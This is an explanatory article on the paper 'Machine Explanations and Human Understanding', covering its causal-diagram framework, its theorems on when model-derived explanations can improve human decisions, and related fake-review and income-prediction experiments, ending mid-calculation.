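# "Machine Explanations and Human Understanding": Chenhao Tan and colleagues on why AI explanations depend on human intuitions

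## What it means to understand a model's prediction

Explainable AI is the field that develops methods for telling people why a machine-learning model made a particular prediction. An explanation might be a few highlighted words in a hotel review that a model has labelled fake, or a few past cases similar to the current one. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022), by Chacha Chen, Shi Feng, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan, uses theory and experiments to examine when such explanations help people. It argues that an explanation computed from the model alone can teach people how the model behaves, but cannot show them where it goes wrong unless they have some knowledge of the task themselves.

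Researchers expected explanations to help engineers debug models and to help doctors and judges make better decisions, but experiments with human participants gave mixed results. The scoping review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with an AI system. Five reported an improvement, six reported no effect and two reported a decline.

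*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest review. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. It therefore did not, on average, achieve what Chen and colleagues call complementary performance, in which a person with AI does better than either alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to these results.

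Two papers from 2026 refine this picture. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on classification tasks and compared showing explanations with showing only the prediction. Explanations added a small gain, the type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 papers were told the correct answer after each case. In experiments with explanations, people working with AI averaged 0.3 standard deviations above the better of person and AI alone when they got this feedback, though the interval includes zero, and 0.31 below when they did not. Only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback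 and none varied it on purpose, so this is a correlation. Still, explanations that helped under some conditions and did harm under others would show little average effect, and Chen and colleagues set out to find those conditions.

Three of the four authors worked at the University of Chicago and Sharma at Microsoft Research. They posted the first version in February 2022, presented a short version at a workshop at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, and published the full paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. In the workshop abstract of *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen and colleagues wrote that three concepts cover "all" existing quantitative measures of understanding, but in the journal abstract they changed "all" to "most". In the body of the paper, they keep the stronger claim that they know of no behavioural measure outside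 the three, and they set aside subjective measures such as mental effort or how useful people find an explanation. "Most" is the safer word because questionnaires can also measure these subjective responses numerically.

### Three things a person might understand

Suppose a lender's model uses yearly income and existing debt to predict whether loan applicants will repay. Each applicant is a point on a plot of debt against income. Applicants in fact repay if their debt is below half their income and default otherwise, so a straight line on the plot separates repayers from defaulters. This line is the task decision boundary, *f*, the mapping from inputs to correct answers. The model has learned a slightly different rule and predicts repayment only when debt is below 40 per cent of income. Its line is the model decision boundary, *g*, the mapping from inputs to the model's predictions.

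An applicant who earns $50,000 and owes $22,000 falls between the two lines, so she would repay, but the model predicts that she will default. Model error, *z*, is 1 for her and everyone else between the lines, and 0 for everyone outside them. In symbols, z(X) = 1 when f(X) ≠ g(X), where X is the input. For each applicant, the three functions give the correct answer Y, the prediction Ŷ (read "Y-hat") and the error Z.

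A loan officer who looks at the plot has an idea of each function, which Chen and colleagues mark with a raised H for "human": *f*ᴴ is the officer's idea of who repays, *g*ᴴ of what the model will predict, and *z*ᴴ of where the model errs. They define understanding as how closely each idea matches the actual function, so perfect understanding means getting every case right. Their main argument concerns local understanding, or understanding one case at a time. They leave global understanding, of the model or task as a whole, to an appendix, though they grant that it is often what people really want.

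Experimenters have to ask people questions to learn their opinions, and the choice of question determines which function the experiment tests. Chen and colleagues collected 32 papers that had tested explanations on people and reported quantitative results, and sorted the measures by function. In one of these papers, Xinru Wang and Ming Yin showed participants profiles of criminal defendants. Asking whether a defendant will reoffend within two years tests a participant's understanding of *f*, while asking what the model will predict for that defendant tests *g*. Asking which feature most influenced the model's predictions, as Wang and Yin also did, tests *g* too. Other experimenters tested *g* by changing the input and asking what the model's output would then be. Measures of trust fall under *z*, because a person who follows the model when it is right and departs from it when it is wrong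 must have some sense of its errors.

| Core function | Value for one case | The person's version | Usual measure in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task decision boundary, *f* | Y, the correct answer | *f*ᴴ, Yᴴ | Accuracy of the person's final decision, made with the AI's help |
| Model decision boundary, *g* | Ŷ, the model's prediction | *g*ᴴ, Ŷᴴ | Accuracy in guessing the model's output |
| Model error, *z* | Z, whether the two differ | *z*ᴴ, Zᴴ | Whether the person follows the model when it is right and not when it is wrong |

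Two of the rows can be merged when there are only two possible answers and people see the model's prediction. Someone who sees the prediction "will reoffend" and judges it wrong has also answered "will not reoffend", so measuring trust in the model gives the same information as measuring the final decision. Guessing the model's output remains separate, and an explanation could make people much better at it without improving their decisions.

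People also differ in which functions they need to understand. A doctor wants the right diagnosis, so the goal is to understand *f*, and the model is only a means to that. A defendant may care about *g*, but most of all about *z*, because an error is grounds for appeal. Developers look for the model's errors so they can change *g*. An auditor needs to understand both *g* and *z* to establish whether the model's predictions and errors comply with the law. A claim that an explanation is helpful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whom the explanation helps and which function it helps them understand.

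### What the person brings to the task

H stands for task-specific human intuitions, meaning whatever a person knows or believes that bears on the task. For reading prostate scans, H includes knowing where the prostate lies and that dark regions can indicate a tumour. For judging whether a film review is favourable, it is the ability to read the language. For predicting reoffending, it might be the idea that older people tend not to reoffend. General abilities, such as telling apart the colours an interface uses to mark important features, do not count. These intuitions may be wrong, and the definition covers prejudices as well as expert knowledge.

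"Machine Explanations and Human Understanding" explains in a footnote why it uses "intuition" rather than "belief" or "prior". It rejects "belief" as too narrow because knowledge does not typically count as belief. Many philosophers would say that it does, but H is clearly meant to include both. It rejects "prior", the statistician's term for what someone thinks before seeing the evidence, because an explanation can itself bring an intuition to mind. For example, a person may never have considered whether the name of a city matters in a hotel review until the software highlights it.

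How much H contains depends on the kind of task. In an emulation task, such as sorting news articles by topic or recognising objects in photographs, people already know the right answer and the model imitates them. Formally, Yᴴ equals Y for every input. In a discovery task, such as spotting fake reviews or predicting reoffending, people do not reliably know the answer. Chen and colleagues take the distinction from earlier work by Tan's group and treat the two as ends of a spectrum, leaving experimenters to decide which end better describes their task. Hopes for complementary performance lie mostly with discovery tasks, but Tan (2023) said in the talk *Towards Human-Centered Explanations of AI Predictions* that human and AI together rarely outperform AI alone on them.

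Vaccaro and colleagues describe a team that ran the same experimental design with fake hotel reviews and with pictures of birds, using an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on both. People alone scored 55 per cent on the reviews and 81 per cent on the birds. With the AI's help they reached 69 per cent on the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90 per cent on the birds, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. This is a hypothesis, and the two tasks differ in other ways too, but the same pattern appears across their whole sample. Combining people and AI improved on people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The pattern also fits the idea that a person needs some understanding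 of *f* to see *z*.

### Reading the diagrams

To reason about this more precisely, Chen and colleagues adapted causal diagrams, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for working out what affects what. Each quantity is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first helps determine the second. Missing arrows matter as much as drawn ones, because a set of rules called d-separation lets the reader work out from them which quantities carry no information about each other once certain others are known.

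One half of the diagram does not include people. An arrow runs from the input X to the prediction Ŷ, and a small square on the arrow represents the model *g*, which produces Ŷ from X. A dashed line connects X and the correct answer Y because Tan and colleagues do not assume which causes the other. In a fake review, for example, the intention to deceive probably shaped the wording, and the wording did not make the review fake. Arrows from Y and Ŷ meet at Z, the model's error, because error is the comparison of the two.

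The other half represents the person, whose three guesses, Yᴴ, Ŷᴴ and Zᴴ, depend on the input X and the person's intuitions H. No other route connects the halves. Given X and H, the guesses are therefore independent of the true values, so a person's opinion can track the truth only as far as the input and those intuitions allow. Dashed lines without arrowheads connect the three guesses. Someone might decide that the model is wrong and then answer accordingly, or settle on an answer and then conclude from it that the model is wrong, and nothing so far favours either order.

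The *show* operator, the paper's notation for revealing a quantity to the person, settles some of these lines. For example, show(Ŷ) means that the person sees the model's prediction. In the diagram, it adds an arrow from Ŷ to Ŷᴴ and deletes every other arrow into Ŷᴴ, so that the person's idea of the prediction matches the prediction itself. Pearl's standard operator, *do*, fixes a variable at some value and cuts the arrows leading into it. *Show* can also create arrows and turn a dashed line into a directed one. It differs too from ordinary conditioning in statistics, which selects part of a single distribution. A judge who has seen a risk score decides by a different process than a judge who has not, so their decisions come from different distributions.

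Chen and colleagues apply the show operator to the correct answer, Y, and to the model's prediction. Each can be shown or not, which gives four situations. Treating a task as emulation amounts to applying show(Y), because the person already has the answer.

A developer debugging a topic classifier is doing an emulation task and can see the model's prediction. The developer also knows the right topic, so comparing the two shows whether the model erred. That settles every local question before any explanation appears. The developer's main questions are global ones about how far the bug extends and whether it is worth fixing. Each case the developer looks at revises H a little, and the revised H carries over to the next case.

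When the prediction is hidden, the developer is like an auditor who knows the right answers and tries to extrapolate what the model will do. Knowledge of Y can inform the developer's guesses about both the prediction and the error, but the link between those two guesses remains unresolved. In a discovery task with the prediction hidden, the person knows neither the answer nor the output, so the operator has nothing to act on and the diagram remains as it was at the start, with every link unresolved.

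Most hopes for AI assistance rest on the remaining situation, a discovery task in which the person can see the model's prediction. For example, a judge setting bail with a risk score knows what the model predicts, but is uncertain both whether the defendant will reoffend and whether the model is mistaken. The dashed line between Yᴴ and Zᴴ has no direction in this situation.

Because that line has no direction, it is hard to support a claim that experimenters often want to make, that people decided better *because* they had learned when to trust the model. In the fake-review experiment, accuracy rose from 55 to 69 per cent once people had the AI's help. Participants may have judged, review by review, whether the model was wrong, and kept or reversed its label accordingly. Or the label may have changed how they saw the review itself, and any view of the model's reliability came afterwards.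 The experiment's records, a label and a final answer for every review, would look the same in both cases, however many people took part. To make the causal claim, the researcher has to add an assumption and state it, for example that people's picture of the model does not change from one case to the next.

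## Why an explanation alone cannot reveal the model's mistakes

Chen and colleagues next add the explanation to their diagrams as a new node, E, and ask which arrows should lead to it. Most methods for explaining a prediction work from the model itself. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, build a simpler imitation of the model around a single case and use it to score how much each feature mattered. Counterfactual methods look for a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. For example, the loan applicant who earns $50,000 and owes $22,000 could learn that the model would have predicted repayment if she had owed less than $20,000. E therefore has arrows from the input X and the model *g*, but none from the correct answer Y or the person's intuitions H.

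The applicant's explanation describes the model accurately. But people with her income in fact repay if they owe less than $25,000, which nobody could work out from the $20,000 figure. To see that the model is wrong about her, a loan officer needs to know something about who repays.

### The two theorems and their proofs

Theorem 1 covers cases in which people cannot see the model's prediction. In these cases, an explanation derived from *g* alone can improve their understanding of the model decision boundary. Chen and colleagues define improvement here as a higher correlation between the person's guess Ŷᴴ and the actual prediction Ŷ.

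Theorem 2 shows that when people see the prediction, an explanation derived from *g* alone cannot raise the correlation between Yᴴ and Y, or between Zᴴ and Z, above its level with the prediction alone. Corollary 2.1 applies this to discovery tasks: unless the researcher assumes something about what people already know or believe, such an explanation cannot lead to complementary performance.

The proofs use the rules of d-separation, under which two quantities are independent if what is already known blocks every path between them. If A leads to B and B leads to C, then A is a clue to C, but someone who already knows B learns nothing more about C from A, so knowing B blocks the path. Knowing B also blocks the path if B leads to both A and C. But if A and C both lead to B, the path is blocked until someone learns B. Model error is an example of such a B, because the prediction and the true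 label both lead to it. Someone who learns that a prediction of "fake" was wrong also learns that the review is genuine.

Theorem 1 depends on the paths between the model's prediction and the person's guess at it. Without an explanation, the only path runs through the input, and it is blocked because the person already knows the input. The explanation opens a second path, from the prediction back to *g*, then to E, then to the guess. The person does not know *g*, so nothing blocks this path. The argument applies to both emulation and discovery tasks. It concerns the best that a rational person could do with the information, so it does not guarantee that real people will do as well.

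The proof of Theorem 2 treats emulation and discovery tasks separately. In an emulation task, a person who sees the prediction already knows whether it is wrong. In a discovery task, every path from E to Y or Z passes through X or *g*, so E is independent of Y and Z given X and *g*. Any information in the explanation about the right answer came from the model, which has already used it to make its prediction. A person with no intuitions about the task therefore does best to follow the prediction every time. The corollary follows because someone who always copies the model is exactly as accurate as the model, and complementary performance requires higher accuracy than the model's.

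Chen and colleagues illustrate both theorems with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort news articles by topic. The software highlights "basketball" in an article that the model has labelled as sport. The alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category, as Theorem 1 allows, but not what sport is or whether the article belongs in that category. If the article were about the profits of a company that makes basketball shoes, a human reader might suspect a mistake on seeing the highlighted word, but the alien could not.

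The phrase "without assumptions about human intuitions" covers two situations. In one, the person has no intuitions at all, like the alien, and the proof is about this case. In the other, the person has intuitions but the researcher assumes nothing about them. An experienced fraud investigator may well outperform a model in this second case, but the researcher has no basis for predicting that she will.

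### Three assumptions, and the case of debugging

The theorem's first condition is that the explanation comes from *g* alone. Chen and colleagues suggest telling people, for example, that the model is 90 per cent accurate when "Chicago" is an important word in a review. That figure comes from checking the model against correct answers, so it contains information about *z* and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also does not apply to similar past cases shown with their correct answers.

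Chen and colleagues' second assumption is that *g* contains nothing that could improve its own prediction. This rules out, for example, a model that accurately estimates the probability that each review is fake but has been set by its developers to answer "fake" only above 70 per cent. An explanation that revealed the probability would let anyone, even the alien, correct the answers for reviews between 50 and 70 per cent.

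Third, the theorems concern local understanding. The person judges one new case, independent of the training data, and does not revise their understanding of the model while doing so.

This last assumption explains why the theorems are consistent with explanations having proved useful for debugging. Chen and colleagues cite work by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, the creators of LIME, who asked people to use its explanations to pick out words that a text classifier should ignore. A developer might see that the model has labelled an article about an election as sport, with the word "race" highlighted. She can tell without an explanation that the label is wrong, but the highlighted word helps her guess which other articles the model will get wrong. Because she knows the right answers, understanding *g* better helps her understand *z* better across many cases.

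Studying many cases would not be enough without that knowledge. In a discovery task, the alien could come to know the model very well by looking at thousands of predictions and explanations. But Chen and colleagues argue in an appendix that the alien would still learn no more about *f* and *z* than the model captures. Telling it the correct answer after each case would remove this limit, because the answers provide information about *f* from outside the model.

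### Spotting errors without making better decisions

Theorem 2 makes a claim about decisions and a claim about model error, and the second is less secure. The following example tests it with invented numbers that do not come from Chen and colleagues. A model makes 100 predictions. It is highly confident about 60 of them and gets 57 of those right. It is less confident about the other 40 and gets 24 right. Of its 19 errors, 16 are among the low-confidence predictions.

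Suppose the explanation reveals the model's confidence, perhaps because the highlights are fainter when confidence is lower. The alien still knows nothing about the task, but it knows that models tend to make more mistakes when their confidence is low. It previously had no reason to flag one prediction over another, but by flagging every low-confidence prediction, it now catches 16 of the 19 errors. The correlation between its flags and the actual errors is about 0.44, an improvement of the kind Theorem 2 rules out.

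The example satisfies all three assumptions: the confidence comes from *g* alone, the alien judges each case separately, and the displayed prediction is still the best available, since even the low-confidence predictions are right 60 per cent of the time. The proof has a gap because it takes X and *g* as given, while the alien cannot read X and does not know *g*. Confidence partly makes up for what the alien cannot read, because it indicates how hard the case is. Chen and colleagues count confidence as an explanation in ten of the studies they surveyed.

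Yet the alien cannot use its flags to make better decisions. With only two possible answers, acting on a flag means reversing the prediction. That would correct 16 errors but make 24 correct answers wrong, so accuracy would fall from 81 to 73. Following the model every time is still the best policy, so the theorem and its corollary are correct about decisions.

Part of the difficulty is how to measure understanding of error. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues measure understanding by accuracy, and the alien's flags also do badly on that measure. The alien correctly judges whether a prediction is right or wrong in 73 of the 100 cases, while someone who never flags anything does so in 81. The theorem still holds on this measure, but only because a person who has found no errors gets the higher score.

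Flags become useful when the alien can do something better with a doubtful case than reverse the prediction. If it could send the 40 doubtful cases to a specialist who gets 90 per cent of them right, the number of correct answers would rise to 57 + 36 = 93. That gain depends on the specialist's knowledge of the task.

### An ideal reasoner gains nothing either

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reach a similar result from the opposite starting point. They value an explanation by how much it improves decisions, and take as their benchmark an ideal Bayesian agent. This agent knows how inputs, predictions and true answers go together, and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. If the agent sees some information V, its expected payoff is

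R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, S) | V ] ],

where S is the true state of the world, *a* an action and *u*(*a*, S) the payoff. The inner expectation is the average payoff of an action given what the agent has seen. The agent picks the action that makes this largest, and the outer expectation averages over everything it might see.

Proposition 1 is that R(X, Ŷ, E) = R(X, Ŷ), so an agent who has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that a signal is at least as valuable for every decision as any other signal produced just by processing it. An agent with the input and the prediction could compute the explanation, and an agent with all three could discard it. Each set of information is therefore at least as valuable as the other, so their values are equal. By the same reasoning, if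 the agent has all the model's inputs, the prediction adds no value either.

An explanation doesn't help the alien, because it knows nothing about the task, or the ideal agent, because it can already extract everything from the input. Neither result applies to a doctor or a judge, who can extract some of what the input contains. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers people an explanation assumes those people fall short of the ideal agent.

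In an appendix, Guo and colleagues describe how an explanation could help agents who do fall short. A "misinformed" agent perceives only a blurred version of the input, like a doctor who overlooks a faint shadow on a scan. An explanation can help this agent if the explanation's connection with the answer is easier to use than the input's. A "misoptimizing" agent has sound beliefs but chooses badly, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation can help this agent estimate how likely the prediction is to be right, and so how much to rely on it. The agent can do this roughly by checking whether the highlighted features match those it would have used.

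Guo and colleagues also consider an uninformed agent that knows neither how inputs relate to answers nor how often the model is right. An explanation can help this agent only if it gives direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. The agent is even worse off than the alien as Chen and colleagues imagine it, because their advice to follow the model makes sense only to someone with reason to think the model is better than chance.

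### An experiment in which explanations raised accuracy

One experiment seems to contradict Theorem 2. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the results and compared people who saw the model's prediction with people who also saw an explanation. Accuracy was 0.10 higher with a heatmap shading the ten words that weigh most in the model, 0.08 higher with similar reviews as examples, and 0.07 higher with random highlights. All three 95 per cent confidence intervals exclude zero.

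This experiment is separate from the fake-review experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. Its model was right 87 per cent of the time. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. Participants who had no help were right 51.1 per cent of the time, about chance. Lai's doctoral thesis, *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (2022), gives figures for how often participants followed the model when it was right and when it was wrong.

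| What participants saw besides the review | Accuracy | Followed the model when it was right | Followed the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 61.9% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Prediction and random highlights | 69.3% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% |

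With the heatmap, participants followed correct predictions 14.3 percentage points more often than with the prediction alone, but they also followed wrong predictions 14.1 points more often. The heatmap made them more willing to follow the model but hardly any better at telling when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose because the model was right far more often than it was wrong.

This greater reliance can explain most or all of the gain in accuracy. If people follow an 87-per-cent-accurate model in more cases picked at random, each extra percentage point of agreement adds 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 points of accuracy. The heatmap raised overall agreement from 64.4 to 78.7 per cent, which should add 10.6 points, and accuracy rose by 10.6. The calculation gives 7.7 points for the similar reviews, against an actual 7.8, and 6.7 for the random highlights, against 7.4. The model was wrong on only about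 42 of the 320 reviews, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement in spotting errors.

Random highlights carry no information about how the model works, yet they produced most of the gain. Lai and Tan report that people followed the model significantly more often with the real heatmap than with the random one, and infer that the real highlights gave them something useful. But the increase was larger when the model was wrong (8.2 points) than when it was right (4.9). Participants also followed the model more when they were told it was only 50 per cent accurate, no better than a coin toss, than when they were told nothing about its accuracy. According to Lai, their own accuracy was 70.1 per cent with that statement and 61.9 per cent without it. It was 65.1 per cent when the statement also explained that this meant "5 out of 10 times".

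The experiment is compatible with Theorem 2 if the theorem describes the best use people could make of the model's prediction. Someone who always followed the model would have scored 87 per cent. Every group scored well below that limit, and the explanations moved people closer to it. If the theorem instead meant that real people will do no better with an explanation than with the prediction alone, it would be false. The results don't cast doubt on the corollary under either reading, because no group outperformed the model. The similar reviews are a poor test in any case, because participants saw one genuine and one fake review from the training data, and those labels gave them information about *f*.

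Lai and Tan also tried showing the heatmap without the prediction and without indicating whether each word suggested a genuine or a fake review. Accuracy rose only from 51.1 to 57.6 per cent. They suspect that even this gain came from three practice reviews that participants had seen with the correct answers. One participant had noticed that the fake practice review was full of "my" and "I", and looked for the same pattern in the other reviews.

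If people had been better than the model at the task, relying on it more would have helped less, or even done harm, because they would have deferred to it in many cases where they disagreed with it and were right. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were favourable, which takes little more than the ability to read. The explanations changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01, and most added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already reflected.

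## How intuitions make explanations useful, and the experiment that tested it

An explanation computed from the model alone contains no new information about the right answer, so people who benefit from one must be combining it with their own knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. A person may already know something that casts doubt on the prediction, but be unable to use it until the explanation shows what the model relied on. Or the explanation may lead a person to work out something new about the task, which helps with later cases.

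The word "Chicago" in hotel reviews can illustrate both. Tan's group used a collection of reviews that Myle Ott and colleagues built and described in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011). It contains real five-star TripAdvisor reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels and fake reviews of the same hotels, written by workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A model trained on this collection treats "Chicago" as a sign that a review is fake.

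### Using what a person already knows

Suppose the software highlights "Chicago" in a review that the model has labelled fake. A reader may doubt the label because they think the city's name has no bearing on whether the writer stayed there. This is an intuition about relevance, meaning which features should matter. Someone who objects to using race to predict reoffending has the same kind of intuition. An intuition about mechanism is about which way a feature should push the prediction. For example, a judge who believes that educated people reoffend less would doubt a prediction that a defendant will reoffend because she is well educated.

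Chen and colleagues represent this in the causal diagram with an arrow from the explanation E to the person's intuitions H. The judge already had her belief about education, but she couldn't use it to spot the model's errors until she knew that the model had relied on education. If her belief is correlated with those errors, her idea of *z* is no longer independent of the actual *z*. When there are only two possible answers, she can correct any error she spots, so complementary performance becomes possible.

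Chen and colleagues warn that wrong intuitions can mislead, and their own example shows how. They use doubt about "Chicago" to illustrate a helpful intuition, but they also describe the word as a reliable sign of a fake in this collection. If the model were right in 90 per cent of the cases where "Chicago" is important, as in their illustration, a reader who reversed 100 such predictions would correct 10 and spoil 90. As with the alien's flags, reversing predictions improves accuracy only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases the reader picks. The model is 87 per cent accurate overall, so a useful intuition has to pick out cases where the model is much less accurate than usual.

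### Learning something new from the model

The city's name is a sign of a fake review, which most people would not expect. One reason is that people who invent a stay have few details to draw on, so they name the city, while a real guest might mention the bathroom or a nearby street. The other is that every review in the collection is about a hotel in Chicago. Someone who works out that invented stays lack detail has learned something about *f* and can apply it to reviews that never mention the city. Chen and colleagues represent this learning as an arrow from the explanation to the person's intuitions at the next time step.

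Understanding the reason also helps a person see where the pattern will fail. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) point out in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* that "Chicago" in a review of a New York hotel could be part of a specific comparison. The model would still count the word as evidence of a fake, as would a person who had only memorised the pattern, but someone who knew why the word mattered in the original reviews could correct the mistake.

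Lai and colleagues asked 16 engineering graduate students to think aloud as they judged whether reviews were genuine or fake. Twelve of the students had first studied examples with the model's most important words highlighted, and seven of these relied on memorising or matching words. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why the words indicated a genuine or fake review, and made up reasons to help them remember. One participant came close to the real reason, and judged a review fake after remarking that it "didn't have anything specific to offer".

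Lai and colleagues then tested five tutorial conditions on online workers, with 80 people in each and another 80 in a control group. Some studied ten highlighted examples, some read guidelines taken from scientific papers, and some did both. Afterwards they judged 20 new reviews without help and were right about 60 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for the model. Only two of the 480 participants outperformed it. The examples produced a small gain, but the highlights may have contributed little to it, because participants also saw the correct label for each example and no group saw the labels alone. The model had classified all ten examples correctly, so studying them gave participants no practice in recognising its mistakes.

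A further experiment, with another 480 people, varied the help participants received while judging reviews after a tutorial. Highlights in a single colour, which show relevance but not direction, did not significantly improve accuracy. Red highlights for words associated with fakes and green for words associated with genuine reviews raised it from about 60 to about 70 per cent. The balance of red and green largely gives away the model's prediction, because the model adds up the weights of the words, so this gain is not clear evidence that people need to know the mechanism as well as the relevance. Showing the prediction as well made no significant further difference, as one would expect if participants could already read it from the colours. Lai and Tan had left direction out of their earlier highlights to avoid revealing the prediction in this way.

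### Advice for researchers

Chen and colleagues want researchers to state which intuitions they expect an explanation to work with. The hypothesis that explanations improve decisions may hold in one experiment and fail in the next because the participants know different things, so neither result generalises. A more useful hypothesis would specify the type of task, whether people are supposed to understand *f*, *g* or *z*, and what they need to know already. Experimenters should then measure or control those intuitions, which Chen and colleagues admit can be very hard in practice.

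They also advise developers to include information about *f* and *z* in the explanations themselves, such as the error rate for similar cases. Much research aims to make explanations faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect how the model works. A judge needs a faithful explanation to assess the model's reasons, but even a perfectly faithful one describes only *g*.

Information about *f* and *z* requires cases with known answers, which are slow to arrive for some discovery tasks. Lai and colleagues mention bail decisions, where it can take a long time to find out what a defendant did. People may also misuse this information, as they did with the accuracy statements in Lai and Tan's experiment.

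### The income experiment

To test the role of intuitions, Chen and colleagues recruited 242 adults in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each participant judged whether each of eight people earned more or less than $50,000 a year. The profiles listed only education and age, and came with a prediction and a highlight on the feature that had supposedly decided it. The researchers made up the profiles, predictions and highlights rather than using a working model, so they could choose exactly when the AI would contradict people's intuitions.

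The 136 people in the regular group saw the names of the features. The other 106 saw "feature A" and "feature B" with values between 0 and 1, so a master's degree appeared as 0.85 on feature A. Chen and colleagues intended this to remove most of the participants' intuitions about the task, especially about which feature mattered more.

The researchers picked income because people generally have ideas about what determines it. They assumed that people would think education more important than age (relevance) and expect income to rise with both (mechanism). But when the regular group answered questions about these beliefs before starting, only 70 of the 136 held all of them, which is a good argument for measuring intuitions rather than assuming them.

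Every profile described either someone aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree or someone aged 46 to 49 with a middle-school education. Age and education therefore always suggested opposite answers, so a participant's answer depended on which one they relied on. The eight profiles covered every combination of person, prediction and highlight.

| Profile | Education | Age | Predicted income | Highlighted feature | Fits relevance? | Fits mechanism? |
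|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Master's | 23–26 | Above $50,000 | Education | Yes | Yes |
| B | Middle school | 46–49 | Below $50,000 | Education | Yes | Yes |
| C | Master's | 23–26 | Below $50,000 | Age | No | Yes |
| D | Middle school | 46–49 | Above $50,000 | Age | No | Yes |
| E | Master's | 23–26 | Below $50,000 | Education | Yes | No |
| F | Middle school | 46–49 | Above $50,000 | Education | Yes | No |
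| G | Master's | 23–26 | Above $50,000 | Age | No | No |
| H | Middle school | 46–49 | Below $50,000 | Age | No | No |

Profile G, for example, is a young person with a master's degree whom the AI predicts to have a high income. Most people would expect this prediction, but the highlighted reason for it is her age, and being young should make a high income less likely.

Participants with the names hidden agreed with the AI's prediction 70.64 per cent of the time, compared with 54.32 per cent for the regular group, a statistically significant difference (t = 7.29, p < 0.001). Chen and colleagues conclude that people without strong intuitions over-rely on AI.

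The data do not justify the word "over-rely". The profiles were fictional, so no answer was right or wrong, and the study did not measure accuracy. The reasoning behind Theorem 2 implies that someone with no intuitions should always follow a model that is better than chance, but participants with the names hidden did so much less often. High agreement also does not show that people are deciding well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised participants' confidence but left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8 per cent compared with 49.8 per cent for the prediction alone. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, people became more confident even when the AI's label differed from the reference label.

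The groups also differed in ways other than whether the feature names were hidden. The regular group had just answered questions about education, age and income, which may have encouraged them to trust their own views. The other group skipped those questions and read that a neural network had combined education, age and many other factors into features A and B. These participants may have deferred to the AI partly because its inputs sounded sophisticated.

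Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly support their theorems. Theorem 2 compares seeing a prediction and an explanation with seeing the prediction alone, but every participant in this experiment saw both a prediction and an explanation.

### Isolating the effect of the explanation

The 70 regular participants who held the assumed intuitions agreed with the AI 90.71 per cent of the time on profiles A and B, where the highlighted feature and the direction both matched those intuitions. Agreement fell to 25.00 per cent on C and D, where the highlight was on the wrong feature, and to 22.14 per cent on E and F, where the direction was wrong. These drops are almost no evidence about explanations, because on C to F the AI predicts a low income for people with master's degrees and a high one for people who left education after middle school. A participant who ignored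 the highlights and judged by education would have disagreed with the AI every time.

Comparing A and B with G and H is informative because only the highlighted feature changes. The education levels and predictions are the same, and the researchers balanced the ages. Agreement was 83.57 per cent on G and H, about 7 points lower than on A and B (t = 2.44, p = 0.017). People who would have given the AI's answer anyway were a little less willing to do so when it came with a bad reason.

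The seven-point difference amounts to ten answers out of 140, eight of which came from the profiles with a master's degree. Agreement on those profiles fell from 85.71 per cent (A) to 74.29 per cent (G), while on the others it fell only from 95.71 per cent (B) to 92.86 per cent (H). The effect may therefore be specific to young graduates, whose incomes are harder to guess.

Chen and colleagues argue that the difference could arise only if participants used the explanation to judge whether the model was wrong, and then chose their answer. But a highlight on "age" may instead have drawn attention to the person being 24, which suggests a low income whatever one thinks of the model. In that case the explanation changed participants' idea of *f* directly. It is also unclear whether disagreeing with the model made participants more accurate. If a young graduate earned more than $50,000, participants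 who rejected the prediction because of its poor explanation got the answer wrong.

### Recalculating the results with names hidden

The paper's appendix lists agreement for each profile, and the column for hidden names contains an error. Its eight entries range from 39.31 to 48.70 per cent and average 45 per cent, which cannot be right if overall agreement was 70.64 per cent. The correction below is a recalculation and does not appear in the paper.

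The entries match sample standard deviations, which measure how much answers vary, instead of averages. If a share *p* of *n* people agree, the standard deviation of their yes-or-no answers is

√( p(1 − p) · n / (n − 1) ).

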